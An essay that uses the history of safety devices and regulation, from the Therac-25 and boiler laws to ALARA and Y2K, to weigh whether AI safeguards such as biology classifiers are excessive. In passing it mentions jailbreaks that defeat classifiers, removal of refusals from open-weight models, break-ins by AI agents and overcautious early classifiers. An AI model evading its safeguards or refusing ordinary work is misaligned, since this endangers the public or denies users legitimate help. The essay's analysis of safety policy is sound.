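The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, removed the safety devices itself. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what followed. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam about 100 times as strong, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into its path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the raw beam.

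The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent this. Its Canadian manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of them on the new machine and relied on software for much of the protection. Companies were increasingly doing the same, either because they thought hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense or because they trusted software more. AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis, yet estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion.

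Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. A normal single dose is about 200 rads, and a hospital physicist estimated that the first victim received at least one dose of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Staff told her that the machine could not have burned her.

Two conveniences made matters worse. Operators had complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, so AECL let them copy data by pressing a single key, and this shortcut played a part in several of the accidents. The machine also stopped often for minor faults, about 40 times on some days according to one therapist, and the messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number. Operators could press "P" to carry on, and they got into the habit of doing so. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the screen showed that a patient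 had received no dose, so the operator tried again four times. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

False alarms waste time, but they do more serious harm by leaving an operator who sees 40 harmless warnings a day with no good way to recognise the dangerous one. After the Hamilton accident, Canadian officials wanted the Therac-25 to shut down completely after a fault in the dose rate. AECL instead let operators resume treatment three times rather than five.

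In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective and asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL installed one, along with a circuit that cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner report that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that had killed patients in Texas, but its hardware interlocks had limited the effects and nobody was hurt. Before the accidents, anyone looking at the Therac-20's record could have concluded that its interlocks did nothing.

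### What people knew about the danger

Users noticed the inconvenience of these devices because they had to fasten a belt or look around a guard every day. The benefit was harder to see because it was usually an accident that did not happen. Early designs tended to be more inconvenient than necessary, as the 1974 interlock was. Fable 5's first biology classifiers had much the same fault, but Anthropic could replace a bad classifier within weeks, whereas the owner of a 1974 car could do little except disconnect the interlock.

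Safety devices gained acceptance in different ways. On steamboats, it took both disasters and better pumps. AECL restored its interlocks only after patients had died. Americans started wearing seat belts after states passed laws and the police enforced them, not because of any single disaster, and by then belts had also become more comfortable. Each of these devices had a sound basic purpose, and a history of safety rules that later proved excessive would make regulators look worse.

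People who argued about boilers and cars could count the dead, though they often understood the causes poorly. In the 1830s many people believed that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which exploded. The federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate, and its researchers disproved the theory by experiment, even blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Their report reached so few people on the rivers that the confusion lasted at least another decade. Congress could still pass a useful law without settling the exact cause, because everyone knew that boilers exploded.

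With AI, the evidence varies by danger. Fraud, deepfakes and break-ins by agents have already happened, so researchers can study them much as inspectors studied accidents, provided companies report them. The strictest safeguards are meant to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Researchers can test whether a model helps with some of the steps, but they can't run the equivalent of the quarry experiment.

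Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without such a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of one were *p* in any one year, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁴. That is 96 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 66 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is more than about 53 per cent. Both a sceptic and a fairly worried person would therefore have expected four years without a catastrophe, and the record doesn't show whether the safeguards made any difference. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, though the models have changed enormously.

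A boiler plate that is strong enough today will hold the same steam pressure next year if the crew maintains it, but a classifier that stops every known jailbreak may fail against a new one, because attackers adapt. A worker who wedges open a machine guard mostly endangers their own hands, and German industry has kept operating with perhaps a third of its guards disabled. Someone who gets past a biology classifier could endanger people who have never used the model, so a rate of tampering that a factory can tolerate might be far too high for AI safeguards.

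## When were complaints of excessive safety right?

Critics of excessive safety were at least partly right in three cases, usually because officials kept a reasonable precaution too long or applied it badly. British law once required motorists to have someone walk ahead of the car, American biologists worked for years under rules against a danger that never appeared, and builders of nuclear plants tore out finished work to meet new standards. Boilers, seat belts and machine guards are weaker examples for the critics, because most of the safety devices worked.

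### Walking in front of the car

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses pass.

Parliament was regulating steam traction engines, since cars did not yet exist. These engines hauled loads and ploughed fields, weighed up to 14 tons and could fill a narrow lane. They frightened horses and strained bridges, so it made sense to send someone ahead. Parliament may have had other motives too. Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, says the Act followed intense lobbying by carriage operators and railways, though the importance of that lobbying is disputed.

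Carl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, and British law treated it as a locomotive. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) describes how a Kent constable saw a Benz pass his cottage at about 8 miles an hour in January 1896. He caught up with it half an hour later and told the driver, a Mr Arnold, that three people should have been in charge of it, one of them walking in front. Fines and costs came to more than £4. The constable didn't mention a flag because Parliament had dropped that requirement in 1878. In November 1896 a new law freed vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour unless officials set a lower limit.

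A writer quoted by Marsden probably overstated the 1865 Act's effect, at least on cars, in saying that it "effectively stopped innovation" in British powered road transport for over 25 years. The petrol car did not exist for the first 21 of the 31 years between the two laws, so the restrictions could have held it back for only about ten years. Britain also had successful railways and cheap coal, which Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023) counts among the reasons British engineers fell behind. But the Act may have discouraged people from improving steam carriages in the 1870s, and there is no way to count the vehicles that were never built.

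The complaint was right once light cars appeared, because Parliament had written its rule for a very different kind of machine and took a decade to exempt the cars. A rule written for today's AI models could go out of date much sooner.

### Gene splicing under guard

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria a resistance gene of a type they did not already have. The other attached genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can copy.

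Scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on how to resume recombinant DNA research. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their two main principles were that researchers should plan containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of their recommendations into strict guidelines in June 1976. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting that same day about banning the research, which would have stopped it at Harvard and MIT. The feared dangers did not materialise, and the NIH loosened the guidelines in 1979 and again in the early 1980s.

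Some scientists thought the whole exercise had been needless. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, had served on the committee behind Berg's letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. By 1977 the controversy left Berg hardly any time for research. Delay also meant that patients waited longer for medicines that came from this research, such as the human insulin that went on sale in the 1980s.

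The more favourable reading is that nobody knew the risk in 1974, and scientists chose a precaution they could relax as they learned more. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most. Officials also had better evidence than the absence of an epidemic. In 1979, for example, researchers who exposed mice to bacteria engineered to carry a mouse virus's DNA reported that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

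The favourable reading is the better one, but it gives the 1976 guidelines too much credit. They included no clear procedure for timely revision, so a proposal to loosen them could look like an attempt to break them. The first official revision took about thirty months, and critics had a good case during that time. The institutes could have answered it by stating in advance which test results would lead them to relax a rule.

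### What made nuclear plants expensive

American nuclear plants cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to build in the 1960s, and those completed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, according to the think tank AEI. Critics of regulation often blame safety rules for the increase.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tested that explanation on the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They modelled its direct cost as the volume of each material multiplied by the cost of putting one unit in place:

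unit cost = price of material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour

If an inspection or a missing tool halves the volume of material a worker installs per hour, the labour cost doubles even if the design stays the same. Eash-Gates and colleagues used construction records, drawings and patents to work out why each part of the formula had changed.

The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The paper attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and safety checks interfering with work on site, about 40 per cent to other declines in productivity, such as those caused by poor morale, and about 30 per cent to research and redesign. Some of the redesign also served safety, so safety's full share may be higher.

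These figures don't apply to whole plants, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the increase in total cost between those years came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules contributed to these indirect costs too, but the researchers did not measure how much.

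The case against regulation is stronger for earlier years. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from a think tank that promotes faster innovation, cites a 1980 study that blamed new regulation for a 176 per cent rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators applied many changes to half-built plants, so crews had to remove or alter completed work. Builders also had to document safety-related parts so thoroughly that some cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial versions.

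Management was also a problem. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews in which skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews. According to AEI, France kept costs fairly steady by building one design repeatedly. That suggests stable designs and rules can matter as much as lenient rules, though the French cost figures may be too low.

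High costs also don't prove that a rule was needless. Early reactor designers overlooked earthquakes until somebody proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually wary of regulation, notes that some rules followed accidents, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It concludes that nobody knows whether the stricter rules as a whole were worth their cost.

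The clearest waste came from changing requirements during construction. Businesses have a similar but less expensive problem when a model's refusals change without notice.

### "As low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years, American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when the doses are already below the legal limit. This principle, known as ALARA, rests on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so no dose is entirely safe.

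In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and the requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). He said in the order that they lacked a sound scientific basis and led to irrational results, such as requiring plants to protect people from radiation below naturally occurring levels. The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules without public consultation.

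The commission supported half of the complaint in its July 2026 response. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that it proposed to remove ALARA but keep the linear model, which it still considered the best basis for protection. The commission argued that people had come to read "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and so spent money on tiny reductions in dose. The American Nuclear Society had made the same criticism. The limit for workers would stay at 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, with training required above 0.1 rem and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem.

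The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, saw no technical or practical basis for the change. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer, argues in ANS's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) that loosening the rules without new evidence won't speed up nuclear development.

The likely savings are small. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, while Eash-Gates and colleagues put the price of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia at $25 billion. The savings estimate leaves out benefits the commission could not quantify. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects clearer rules to help companies design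 small reactors faster.

The savings could also disappear if doses rise. The proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable amount to spend on reducing exposure. A person-rem measures the total dose across a group, so 100 workers who each receive 0.01 rem together receive one person-rem. At that price, the $9.53 million in savings is equivalent to about 1,830 person-rem. If dropping ALARA raised the yearly total dose by more than that, the extra harm would outweigh the measured savings. The commission expects the remaining rules and industry habits to keep doses low. AIP, a physics organisation, reported that the commission's final rules were due in November 2026.

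### Do protected people take more risks?

Another objection is that safety devices fail because people respond to them by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who speeds arrives sooner but is more likely to crash. A device that makes crashes less deadly makes speeding less dangerous for the driver, who may therefore speed more. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

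Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the safety devices American law required. Peltzman used figures from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how deaths varied with factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers, then predicted what would have happened from 1966 to 1972 without the new rules. Actual death rates were no lower than his predictions. The yearly figures suggested that fewer people had died inside cars but more pedestrians had been killed, which would be expected if drivers had become careless. A comparison between states did not show the same shift.

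Some risk compensation is easy to believe, but complete compensation requires a lot of extra crashes. If a seat belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by 45 per cent but makes the driver crash more often by a fraction *f*, the driver's overall risk becomes:

0.55 × (1 + *f*)

The driver loses the whole benefit of the belt only if crashes rise by 82 per cent (*f* = 0.82). If they rise by 10 per cent, the driver's risk still falls by about 40 per cent, but pedestrians, whom the belt doesn't protect, face 10 per cent more danger.

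Peltzman's result also has a simpler possible explanation. Few drivers wore their belts in those years, and an unworn belt can't save anyone.

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, used better data. It compared belt use and deaths across American states from 1983 to 1997, as states adopted belt laws at different times. If belts made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died as belt use rose. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belts saved lives overall, though considerably fewer than the government had estimated. One possible reason is that the most reckless drivers are the last to start wearing belts.

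Racing drivers seem to drive more recklessly as their cars become safer. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found this pattern in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed than commuters do.

AI companies are also competing to move quickly. A good safety classifier may lead a company to release a more capable model than it otherwise would, much as Anthropic relied on its classifiers to offer Fable 5 to everyone. Customers benefit from that decision, but the public may get less protection than a test of the classifier alone suggests.

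### When prevention looks needless

The *preparedness paradox* is that successful prevention can look unnecessary because the disaster never happens. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs in the United States alone. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

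The quiet new year could not settle the question. By the rules of probability, evidence changes the odds between two explanations in this way:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the danger was real and repaired ÷ chance of the evidence if it was never serious)

Both explanations predict a quiet night, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely move.

Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States did, yet they also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending had therefore been unnecessary, and that people could have fixed many systems after they failed.

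That is good evidence of waste, but it doesn't show that all the repairs were needless. Some of the less prepared countries relied less on old software, and all of them could use products that foreign suppliers had already corrected. Some unrepaired faults did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile, but checking every office machine was not.

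The paradox can also protect useless measures from criticism. Around 1900, farmers in Austria and northern Italy fired thousands of cannons at storm clouds to prevent hail. When no hail fell, they could credit the cannons, using the same argument as a programmer who had prevented a real computer failure. If hail fell anyway, they could say they had fired too late. Official trials discredited the practice after hail struck the areas the cannons were supposed to protect.

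The absence of a disaster is therefore not enough evidence that a safeguard prevented one. AI developers can also examine what their classifiers blocked, or switch off a safeguard in a sealed test and see what the model does. Open-weight models are roughly comparable to the countries that prepared less, because users can remove the models' refusals. If an open-weight model had the same dangerous ability as a restricted model and caused no harm after years of wide use, the restriction would look less necessary. For now, the best open-weight models are some months behind the most capable models, so researchers can't use them to learn what the most capable models would do without safeguards.

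### The price of preventing a death

Officials often judge a safety rule by comparing its cost per death prevented with the *value of a statistical life*, which reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,370 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation set that value for 2024.

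Suppose carmakers sell 15 million cars a year. A $50 sensor in every car would cost $750 million. If it prevented 150 deaths over the cars' lifetimes, that would be $5 million per death prevented, which is good value. A $300 camera that prevented 30 deaths would cost $4.5 billion, or $150 million per death prevented, and its critics would be right to call it excessive. That $4.5 billion would prevent 900 deaths if it were spent as effectively as the money for the sensor, so excessive safety in one place can lead to more deaths elsewhere.

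Nuisance also counts against a safety device. If a device wastes ten seconds a day for each of 100 million drivers, they lose about 101 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about $2 billion, so the device would have to prevent about 148 deaths a year to justify the delay. By this reasoning, the drivers who hated the 1974 interlock were complaining about a real loss, though it was small compared with the lives the device could have saved.

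The method suits common dangers because officials can count deaths before and after a change. It is harder to apply when the feared harm is rare, vast and unprecedented, as with a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and slightly lowers the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that would kill 10 million people.

| Cut in the yearly chance of the epidemic | Deaths prevented per year, on average | Cost per death prevented |
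|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $1 billion |

The safeguard is well worth having in the top row and very wasteful in the bottom one. Nobody can determine from accident records which row is right, or how large the harm *H* is in the blocking threshold for a classifier.

The value of a statistical life is also a doubtful measure at this scale. Multiplying $13.7 million by 10 million deaths gives $137 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. What people will pay to avoid small, separate risks is a poor guide to what they would sacrifice to keep a society from losing millions of people at once. If a guess about a tiny probability is enough to justify one billion-dollar safeguard, it can justify any number of them, including some as useless as hail cannons, though a sceptic who sets the probability at zero is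 also guessing.

Comparing how much computing safety measures use is still useful when the probability is unknown. Anthropic's two-stage classifier gave better protection than its predecessor with less than a twentieth of the computing, so it is the better choice in every row of the table.
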